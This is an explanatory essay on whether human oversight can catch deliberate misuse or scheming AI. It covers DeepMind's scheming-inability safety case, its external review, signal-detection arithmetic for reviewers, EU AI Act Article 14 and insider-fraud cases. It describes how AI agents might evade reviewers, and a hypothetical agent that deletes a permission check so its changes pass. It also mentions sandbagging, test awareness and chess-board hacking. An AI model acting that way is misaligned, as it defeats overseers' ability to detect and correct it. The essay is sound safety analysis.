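# Whether human oversight can be relied on to catch deliberate misuse or unsafe AI behaviour

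## What human oversight is asked to catch

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system or check its work, and have the power to stop or correct it. The overseer may be a radiologist correcting a machine-written report or an engineer reading an AI system's code before it goes live. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as one of several safety layers, and one that requires somebody to assign the role, train people for it and give them time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. AI developers also rely on it when they argue that a system is safe to use, because they assume a person would notice and step in if the system did something dangerous or somebody used it for something dangerous. Researchers disagree about how reliable that assumption is, especially when the harm is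 intentional and a person or the AI system is hiding it.

Unsafe changes can be hard to spot in an ordinary code review. For example, a software company might use an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to maintain the code behind its customer accounts. The agent submits a 400-line change that speeds up a nightly data export, and an engineer has to approve or reject it. The tests pass and the export is faster, but in the middle of the change, the agent has deleted a line that checked whether the person requesting the export had permission to see the records. If the engineer approves the change, anyone on the company network can copy the customer file.

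That deletion could have at least three explanations. The agent may have mistaken the line for leftover code because the note explaining its purpose was in a document the agent hadn't been given. A colleague who plans to sell the records may have told the agent to remove it. Or the agent may have removed the permission check without being asked, because the check kept blocking its changes and its training had rewarded accepted changes. The engineer sees the same text on the screen in every case.

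In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable future AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort such histories by who, if anyone, has the bad intent. The colleague's scheme is misuse, because a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The agent clearing its own path is misalignment, because the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The deletion caused by a missing document is a mistake, because the system did not know that its output would lead to harm. They add structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing a single person or system would not have prevented. If every team in an industry trims its review time a little to keep up with the others, the eventual damage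 is structural and cannot be found in any single decision to approve or reject.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it. The size of the damage doesn't reveal its cause either. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them very unlikely. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) are less confident of this, and cite two single changes that got past ordinary controls without any covert intent. In August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company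 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

The engineer should reject the change whatever its cause, but what she does next depends on the cause. If it was a mistake, she restores the line and gives the agent the missing document. If it was misuse, somebody should check what else the colleague has requested. If the agent made the change unprompted, every other change it has submitted is suspect, including those she has already approved.

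### What "deliberate" can mean for an AI system

Misalignment, as Google DeepMind uses the word, covers much more than plotting. Shah and colleagues interpret what a system "knows" broadly, so they include a loan-scoring model that marks applicants down for belonging to a minority group. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to state the factor, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the surroundings, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a system that tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a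 funeral.

Deliberate acts are a narrower category. They are chosen because they serve an aim that the rules or the overseers forbid, and they are often hidden. People routinely describe each other's acts as deliberate, but applying the term to an AI system requires a test that does not depend on whether the system has an inner mental life. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) proposed one. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises it, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose one course of action over another. The test is to suppose that the outcome were guaranteed whichever action the agent chose. If the alternative would then be just as good from the agent's point of view, the outcome was the reason for its choice.

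To apply the test to the deleted line, suppose the agent's later changes were certain to go through whether or not the permission check stayed. If the agent would then just as readily submit a version that keeps the check, it deleted the line to get those changes through, and the deletion was deliberate. If it would still remove the line because it looked like dead code, getting the changes through was not the reason. The test doesn't require a view on consciousness, but it does require comparing what the agent did with what it would have done. Engineers can approximate this comparison by rerunning the agent many times in a copy of the codebase, but a reviewer who has a single change to examine and more waiting cannot.

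Definitions of deception also often refer to behaviour rather than mental states. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, applies the word to behaviour that induces false beliefs and serves the system's objectives, "regardless of mental-state analogues". This probably does not remove the need to know what a system believes entirely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a false statement is strategic or a mere reflex depends on what the model believes, even on a functional view of belief, and that language models' beliefs are less stable and more context-dependent than those of people or animals.

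In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read far too much into what the animals signed. They argue that many studies never rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a model following an instruction, playing a role or making a mistake, though they do not deny that AI systems may scheme. One chess experiment they discuss reported that AI models often "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which they accept as a fair basis for the claim. But the experimenters also counted moves that were merely unexpected, on the theory that these might be meant to confuse the opponent, when they could simply have been bad moves.

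If researchers with complete transcripts struggle to tell a deliberate act from a blunder, a working reviewer will often have to respond to the harm first and determine the cause later. But anyone measuring how often reviewers succeed needs to separate accidents from sabotage, because a high overall success rate could come almost entirely from catching accidents.

### From noticing to stopping

Catching a problem involves several steps. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They also distinguish detecting a cue from interpreting it correctly. The engineer must first notice that the line is gone, then work out that its absence exposes customer records. She must then decide that the danger is worth holding up a release her team is waiting for. Finally, the release has to stop, which it won't if the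 agent's changes go live on a timer while reviews are pending.

Some cases are lost at each step. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers notice 80 of 100 harmful changes, and each of the three later steps succeeds for 90% of the cases that reach it. The reviewers would then stop about 58 of the 100. A study that reports how many changes reviewers noticed measures only the first step.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions, all of which the human overseer must meet for the whole chain to work.

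The first is causal power, which means that the overseer's action can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not provide this power, and neither does a comment box that nobody reads. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. The engineer needs to know what the missing line was for, but she does not need to understand all 400 lines. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says without enough checking, undermines this condition.

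The third is self-control, which means the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. Time pressure mostly limits the overseer's knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

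The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. This condition often fails in undramatic ways. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to guard against unfair rejections by an AI system can conflict with the duty to invite only the best candidates to interview. The condition fails completely when the overseer is the one misusing the system, as in their example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system wherever it ranks people of colour highly.

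Safety arguments can easily overlook misuse by the overseer, because they usually picture a bad user and a good reviewer as separate people. Gaube and colleagues note that "user" and "overseer" are roles, and that one person can hold both. Suppose the colleague who wants the customer records is also the engineer on review duty that night. He has the power to reject the change, knows exactly what the deleted line did, and is alert. He meets three of the four conditions and lacks only the intention to prevent harm, so he approves the change. Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so he is fully responsible for the outcome even though his review provides no protection. More training or a better interface would only help him understand the harm he is approving. A second reviewer whom he does not control might help.

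### Detection, false alarms and rare events

Even an honest and attentive reviewer has to judge uncertain evidence, and signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how well she does it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in.

In a simple model of review, every case leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. The levels for harmless cases form a bell curve, and those for harmful cases form a second bell curve centred higher. The curves overlap because some innocent work looks odd and some harmful work looks fine. The reviewer raises an alarm whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold she has chosen. Her detection rate is the share of harmful cases above the threshold, and the remaining harmful cases are misses. Her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless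 cases above the threshold.

So two separate things determine her results. One is where she puts the threshold. The other is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves, written d' ("d-prime") and measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. A reviewer who flags the same share of harmful and harmless cases has a d' of zero, however many cases she flags.

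Suppose reviewers check 100,000 sessions of an AI system's use and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in a thousand. If the reviewers detect 80% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, their d' is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. They raise 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.6% of all alarms are true. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the team spends roughly 846 hours to find 80 harmful sessions and misses the other 20.

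The false alarms far outnumber the true ones because harmful sessions are so rare. If one session in ten were harmful, the same reviewers would raise 8,000 true alarms and 4,500 false ones, so 64% of alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is also a useless measure here, because someone who approved all 100,000 sessions without opening one would be right 99.9% of the time.

A team overwhelmed by false alarms will be tempted to raise its threshold. The table changes only the threshold and keeps d' and the base rate as they were.

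| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 95 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 27 | 100 | 21% |

In the bottom row, the reviewers have a light workload but miss almost three quarters of the harm. Workplace rules can push a team down the table without anyone intending it. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who may let a doubtful output pass because they must file a report whenever they overrule the system. Such a rule need not make anyone worse at telling harmful from harmless, but it makes raising an alarm more work. The team may not notice the effect, because its log lists every alarm it raised but not the sessions it wrongly let through.

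d' describes how well a reviewer distinguishes a particular kind of case, so it isn't a fixed trait of the reviewer. The same engineer might separate sloppy code from sound code very well but barely separate disguised sabotage from sound code, because whoever disguises the sabotage is trying to push the two curves together. How far they can push them depends on the adversary model, which states what a deliberate actor is assumed to know, want and be able to do.

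Such figures often end up in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in that argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar and Hunter, 2026) gives unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. If a step concerned sabotage, its reliance on a detection rate measured only on honest mistakes would be a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method that treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe.

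## The case for counting on ordinary oversight

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that openly relies on default oversight, the ordinary supervision an organisation applies to its staff. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argue that even if the model had bad aims, it was not skilled enough to get past the people around it and cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. Scheming means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim the model's developers do not share.

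The argument compares AI systems to employees. Companies give thousands of people enough access to do serious damage and supervise them with little more than managers, code review and access rules, yet staff rarely bring those companies down. If an AI system is under the same supervision and is no better than an average employee at hiding what it does, it shouldn't manage to do much damage either.

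### How the argument works

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets the argument out as two claims. To cause severe harm through scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Writing H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth at that level and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

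H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore, not H

The argument is logically valid, and a model passes if it lacks any one of the abilities. For example, a model that understood its surroundings perfectly but hid its actions badly would pass.

Stealth here includes acting covertly while appearing helpful, evading oversight and covering one's tracks. Situational awareness means knowing how companies deploy and monitor language models, using that knowledge to achieve a goal, and seeking out more of it. Phuong and colleagues ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The external reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on the tests, but weak evidence that it would lack them in real use.

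Oversight determines how much stealth a model needs. With nobody watching, it would need none. Phuong and colleagues arrived at "top human-level" by reasoning from people to AI systems:

1. Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.
2. AI agents will work under oversight at least as strong as the oversight of human employees.
3. AI agents resemble humans in the ways that matter for oversight.
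4. So an AI agent would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.

Taken literally, "cannot" rules out every human, which would mean that even top human-level stealth is not enough. The safety case also contains a weaker claim, that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. This claim is easier to defend because it fits the conclusion and one successful saboteur would not refute it. Phuong and colleagues support it with a short argument, which the external review calls "an intuitive analogy".

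The claim also concerns only severe harm. In Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, Shah and colleagues define this as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and leave the exact threshold to society. The external reviewers needed a number, so they chose a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The stolen customer file from the earlier example probably falls far below that, as does Knight Capital's $460 million loss, although the reviewers use it as a counterexample. The CrowdStrike update qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but it was an accident. A defender of ordinary oversight can therefore admit that it misses a great deal and still believe it would stop a plot on that scale.

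### The doubts its authors raised

Phuong and colleagues also listed ways their argument could fail. Several concern the assumption that AI agents will get as much oversight as staff. Reviewers may face large volumes of AI-generated code, developers can save money by checking less of it, and people may trust an AI system more than they trust each other. Suppose an engineer has two hours a day for reviews. If her colleagues submit five changes, she can spend 24 minutes on each. If an agent submits 50, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, though the company can still truthfully say that an engineer reviews every change.

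Oversight that works on people may also work less well on AI systems. An AI system may act too fast for anyone to respond. It may write code that its reviewers can't understand, so it would hardly need to hide anything. It may also have far more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee, so it could succeed with less stealth.

How much those extra opportunities matter depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An employee who deliberately deletes a permission check will probably lose his access once somebody finds out. But if the engineer treats the agent's deletion as a bug, she restores the line and the agent keeps working, as does every other copy of it in the company. Being caught then has almost no consequences for the agent, and it can try again.

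Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that their tests also have weaknesses. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage of code or research, and the human comparison groups were small and noisy. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, or deliberately underperformed. Better tools might later bring out abilities that the tests missed. The researchers considered these doubts important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future and to cover the model's immediate successors for four months.

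AI systems have since become much more capable. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect that arguments from inability will soon stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The claim about human oversight may still be true, but if oversight stops all but the most skilled people, it offers no assurance against a system as skilled as they are.

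Barrett and colleagues also point out that the safety case depends on conditions at Google DeepMind as well as on the model. A customer who buys the model does not get Google DeepMind's reviewers, so a small firm that deploys it with one overworked engineer would need its own safety case.

If supervision stops nearly all employees from causing severe harm, it should also stop most of those who try to do it with an AI system. But the historical record comes mostly from employees who had no help from AI. Barrett and colleagues compared their own trial safety case with guidance on insider threats and found they had overlooked the possibility that an AI system makes a malicious employee more skilled, or helps someone else get into the company's systems. The argument also hardly applies to misuse by customers, since no manager supervises them.

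### Why ordinary supervision might work

Guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for an insider to do harm. Ordinary supervision mostly affects opportunity and motivation, by limiting what people can do unobserved and giving them a reason not to try.

A harmful plan usually takes several steps, and different people could notice each one. The colleague who wants to sell the customer records has to get the agent to delete the permission check, get the change past the reviewer, run the export, move the file off the network and find a buyer. If the reviewer misses the deleted line, the security team could still spot the transfer. The company can stop him if one person notices in time. Larger plots may offer more chances to catch them. The external reviewers outlined four stages by which an AI system might directly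 cause severe harm, from learning about its surroundings to doing the damage. They also warned that each action might look innocent alone, so the extra chances help only if somebody connects what different people have seen.

Colleagues also know things that are not in the code. The manager of the billing team may know that only three people ever run the export, so a change that opens it to everyone would look strange to her even if the code were well written. An outside auditor could easily miss this, even with a complete record of the change. People have less of this background knowledge about an AI agent. They cannot watch it for personal warning signs such as money troubles, but they can learn which files it normally accesses and ask why it has started accessing others.

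Oversight can also work by deterrence. An employee who expects to be caught risks losing his job, his reputation and perhaps his liberty, so supervision can prevent an attempt that it might not have detected. An AI system pursuing a forbidden aim might also hold back if discovery would lead its developer to retrain it or shut it down. Whether a particular system responds this way is an empirical question. One that does is harder to test, because it will also behave well in a test it recognises, so its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks no one is watching.

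Finally, a reviewer does not have to be certain before she acts. She can ask the colleague why he wanted the change, look through the agent's earlier work or suspend its access for an afternoon. Following up in this way can substantially improve detection compared with a single review. In the earlier illustration of 100,000 sessions, reviewers with a low threshold caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flagged 19,980 harmless ones. Suppose a second person spends a minute on every flagged session, clears 95% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones. That leaves about 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, whereas a single review with the same number of false alarms caught only 56 harmful sessions.

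The second review takes about 335 hours, and those figures depend on it being very accurate. It probably won't be if the second reviewer only rereads the same screen, because whatever fooled the first reviewer may fool her too. She needs new evidence, such as a conversation with the person who made the request. Ordinary organisations are fairly good at producing that kind of evidence about people, since colleagues can call each other, check a story with somebody else and remember what happened last time.

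### How European law relies on human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act relies on this oversight particularly where those risks persist despite its other requirements for these systems.

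The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can build oversight measures into the product. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

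The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this duty, finds that it will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn an overseer about the bias, but the deployer sets her workload. If she has fifteen seconds for each case, the warning won't give her time to disagree with the system.

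Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers risks from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not depend on intent, so it can cover a recruiter who uses a screening tool to quietly remove everyone over fifty, if such behaviour was foreseeable. The OECD's AI principles, as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, explicitly list "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" among the sources of problems that oversight could prevent.

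It is harder to tell whether Article 14 covers deliberately unsafe behaviour by the AI system itself. It seems to, since this behaviour might occur while the company is using the system exactly as intended. But the article does not instruct overseers to expect concealment or require anyone to show how often they would detect it. A company could therefore comply with the oversight requirement without knowing how often its reviewers catch deliberate acts. The law is good evidence that legislators expect people to reduce risk, but weak evidence that people will catch a person or AI system trying to deceive them.

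These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

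The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* takes AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and obliges the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Article 14 of the Act is a future obligation, so it is not yet a safeguard.

### What would have to be true

A company that wants to rely on ordinary oversight needs claims that evidence could contradict. Barrett and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's argument to RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. They withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees, although they had not disproved it. Nobody had quantified the assumption and no measurement was relevant to it, so no evidence could contradict it, and they concluded that it gave the safety case no support.

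They replaced it with a detection target. RobotCorp's checks must catch a stated share of planted harmful changes, written to match a stated adversary model, with a false-alarm rate its developers can sustain. The checks include automated tools and human reviewers, and the safety case never assumes that a reviewer can outsmart the agent. Barrett and colleagues did not set the target, and no one has yet gathered any of the evidence for it.

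The right target depends on what other safeguards stand between a missed change and an injury. RobotCorp's safety case allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of unacceptable harm through scheming over three months. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making one serious attempt in that time. RobotCorp's safeguards together can then miss at most one attempt in 400, so they must stop 99.75% of them. If physical limits on the robots would independently prevent harm from 95% of the bad code that gets through, the code checks only need to catch 95%. The same reviewers could therefore be good enough for a slow robot behind a barrier but far from good enough for a fast one without physical limits.

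A company can't judge its reviewers by a clean record unless it also knows how many people attempted sabotage. Ten years without sabotage could mean that reviewers stopped every attempt or that nobody tried. Even reviewers who catch only half of all attempts would have a one in eight chance of stopping three out of three.

The modest version of Google DeepMind's argument holds only if all five statements in the table are true of the organisation using the AI system.

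| What would have to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. | Count known attempts, including those discovered years later, and stage others in which trusted employees of varying skill play the saboteur. |
| AI agents get at least as much scrutiny as employees. | Compare the review time per change, the share of changes that a person actually reads, and the access that agents and employees have. |
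| Reviewers catch harmful work by AI agents as reliably as harmful work by people. | Plant matched harmful changes in both kinds of work, at normal speed and volume, and compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. |
| Somebody can stop the harm in time. | Raise a realistic alarm without warning and record whether staff stop every copy of the agent before the simulated damage occurs. |
| The AI system is less stealthy than the most skilled humans. | Test it with the tools and memory it will have at work, and compare it with a large group of skilled people. |

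## The case against assuming that reviewers will notice

Google DeepMind's safety case depends on people stopping all but the most skilled insiders, including when the insider is an AI agent. Six outside reviewers looked for evidence for this and found very little, as they reported in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the AI safety organisation SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

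The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method under which a safety case is acceptable only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They read the case separately before comparing notes, to avoid groupthink. They then drew a model of the whole system, including the developer who sets a task, the person who approves the result and the tools in between, and searched every step of the argument for reasons it might fail. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards believing it was safe.

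In Google DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm rests on "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data behind this label, only a comparison with employees. They called the comparison an intuitive analogy but thought it was a plausible starting point.

This may be a harsh standard for Google DeepMind's paper. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it as if a release depended on it. They had little contact with the company and acknowledge that the gaps are typical of the field. They tried to show only that the safety case had not ruled out severe harm, not that it would happen.

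### Why supervising an AI agent is different from supervising staff

The reviewers gave five reasons to doubt that human oversight can be relied on. Google DeepMind had not specified the oversight or shown that it works on people. AI systems differ from staff, companies have incentives to weaken oversight, and human reviewers fail in predictable ways.

Nobody can assess "default oversight" without knowing what it consists of. The safety case doesn't specify who approves an agent's work, how quickly someone can intervene or who can shut the agent down. It also doesn't make clear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In the deleted permission check example, the company's safety could depend on whether one engineer or two must approve the change, and whether anybody can withdraw it on a Sunday night.

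A developer may have good reason to keep such details private, since they would also help an attacker. The reviewers accept this but want the developer to state that the evidence exists and show it to trusted outsiders.

The safety case acknowledged that AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can read. The external review adds that many agents may be copies of one model. If a company runs 500 copies of an agent, a bad goal in one is probably present in all of them, whereas 500 engineers are unlikely to all want the same forbidden thing at once. Even if each copy has only modest access, together they could reach almost everything on the company's network. Organisations designed their supervision mostly with a single bad employee in mind.

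An agent may also need less skill than a human saboteur, because the software around it can supply information about the company that an outsider would have to discover. A test of the model alone could therefore underestimate what the agent can do when deployed. The agent may even help write the software that monitors its successors, in which case the oversight is no longer independent of the AI it oversees.

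AI systems are in some ways easier to oversee than people. A company can record every command an agent runs and replay its work from the same starting point, which few employees would tolerate. But the company has to build the tools for this and pay people to use them. The safety case relied on supervision like that of ordinary staff, which doesn't include these tools.

Companies also have incentives to let oversight weaken. The reviewers describe a gradual drift that starts when a team uses an agent for low-risk jobs such as writing tests. The agent does well, so the team gives it harder work and checks less of it. Eventually the agent writes most of the new software, and nobody fully understands the result. This can happen even if the agent has no bad aims. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between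 how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it explains how the drift could happen but not how common it is.

A defender can point out that companies also have strong incentives to avoid disasters, and that a developer could commit to a fixed level of oversight. The reviewers similarly suggest tying the safety case to named oversight mechanisms and no longer relying on it if those mechanisms are missing. That would answer the objection about incentives, but it would not show how well the mechanisms work.

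Human reviewers can miss problems for predictable reasons, including automation bias, fatigue from too many alerts, time pressure and mistaken ideas about what an agent can access. They can also be manipulated, and Google DeepMind's own tests found that models could sometimes sway people's decisions without being caught. The best reply is that an organisation can plan for predictable failings, for instance by limiting how many cases each reviewer handles. But a safety case that relies on such measures has to describe them and show that they work.

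### Two accidents and a fraud

The reviewers cited Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and the French bank Société Générale to show that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent people from causing severe harm. Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024 released faulty software by accident.

The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, because people under ordinary oversight evidently can cause severe harm. But neither accident involved sabotage, so neither shows how often reviewers miss it. A defender of the premise could argue that sabotage gives colleagues more to notice than a mistake does, such as a motive or an evasive answer.

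We can learn more from the accidents about how much stealth a saboteur would need. As the external review points out, the damage in both cases required privileged access to live systems and a failure of ordinary controls, but no skill at hiding anything. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, so a saboteur would have had to hide the flaw only until the code went live. Even catching the saboteur immediately after that would not have recovered any of the money the firm had already lost.

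Société Générale is a better test because the act was deliberate. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in the bank's equity derivatives division, took large unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. The Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008) put the bank's loss at €4.9 billion, far above the $1 billion that the external reviewers counted as severe. Kerviel does not seem to have wanted the bank to lose money, but his trades served an aim that its rules forbade.

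Société Générale's investigators traced Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised activity back to 2005, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. *SocGen controls lacked depth*, in International Business Times, reported that the bank's controls failed to identify the fraud before 18 January 2008. The fraud therefore lasted two to three years.

The fraud lasted that long despite warnings. The investigators found that Kerviel's immediate supervisor had no trading experience and was too tolerant of the risks he took. Neither the supervisor nor the supervisor's boss adequately reviewed Kerviel's activities or reacted to alerts that would have led them to the concealed positions. The control staff were more diligent. Société Générale's internal inspection report found that they rarely broke procedure, but did not systematically check beyond what the procedures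 required. Staff who follow every rule can still miss a fraud that the rules weren't written to catch.

Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, and they denied it. Mediapart, a French news site, described a report which found that the growing number of alerts in 2007 made the direct superior's ignorance "barely plausible". If the superiors knew, they chose not to stop him, and better detection would not have helped. If they didn't know, they received the evidence and failed to interpret it. Either way, the bank's systems raised alerts, and the people who could have stopped the trading did not.

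The bank's auditors also suspected that a trading assistant had registered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant. If they were right, the fraud weakens the idea that a plot with many steps gives many colleagues a chance to notice it, because some of those colleagues may be helping.

Defenders of ordinary oversight could count Kerviel among the most skilled humans, whom Google DeepMind never claimed oversight would stop. Dark Reading's *Societe Generale Offers Findings on Breach Investigation* described him as creative and "security-savvy", but also described a supervisor who knew little about trading and an environment without proper controls. He may have needed much less skill than he would have under a better supervisor. And if anyone who succeeds counts as highly skilled, no fraud could contradict Google DeepMind's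 claim about oversight. Testing it requires somebody to rate the person's skill without knowing whether the scheme worked.

### Why warnings are easy to explain away

Kerviel's supervisors were not necessarily incompetent, because dismissing a single warning is often reasonable. Serious fraud is rare, so most alerts about it are false. If one in every 10,000 employees is running a serious fraud, and an alert goes off for half of the fraudsters and 1% of honest staff, a manager who assumes that an alert has an innocent explanation will be right about 99.5% of the time.

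Repeated alerts should change the manager's mind quickly. Each alert is 50 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest employee, so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 50. If the alerts are independent, the probability of fraud is about 0.5% after one, 20% after two and 93% after three. But a manager who considers each alert separately starts again from one in 10,000 every time, and can dismiss a long series of them because each dismissal looks reasonable.

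Real alerts are rarely independent, since one harmless habit could set off several. That is a good reason to look into the habit, but that kind of follow-up didn't happen at Société Générale. It could also be missed with an AI agent if the engineer keeps fixing each missing permission check as a separate bug.

Organisations that take security much more seriously than a software company also have trouble with insiders. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were probably responsible for the other thefts too, because somebody took bulk material covertly and nobody realised it was missing. They also describe a bomber who set off explosives directly on top of a reactor's steel pressure vessel, apparently to send a message to management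 rather than to spread radioactivity.

Insiders also commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. A later collection of insider cases, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), includes the shooting at the US Army base Fort Hood and the anthrax letters. The organisations involved had guards and security rules that most employers lack.

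But these cases do not show how often supervisors catch insiders because, as with a company's clean record, we don't know how many attempts there were. If insiders commit every successful theft, then outsiders rarely get in, but most insiders who try to steal may still fail.

The best general reply to arguments from history is that failures become famous, while a manager who quietly talks an employee out of something stupid leaves no record. The public would see one notorious fraud whether a bank had stopped 99 schemes out of 100 or had missed the only one.

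However, the record also leaves out failures. A theft that nobody notices doesn't become famous either, and an organisation that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but that nothing comparable exists for nuclear security. The historical cases therefore show that ordinary oversight sometimes misses deliberate acts with enormous consequences, but they don't support any estimate, high or low, of how often it catches them.

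### Oversight as an excuse for unsafe systems

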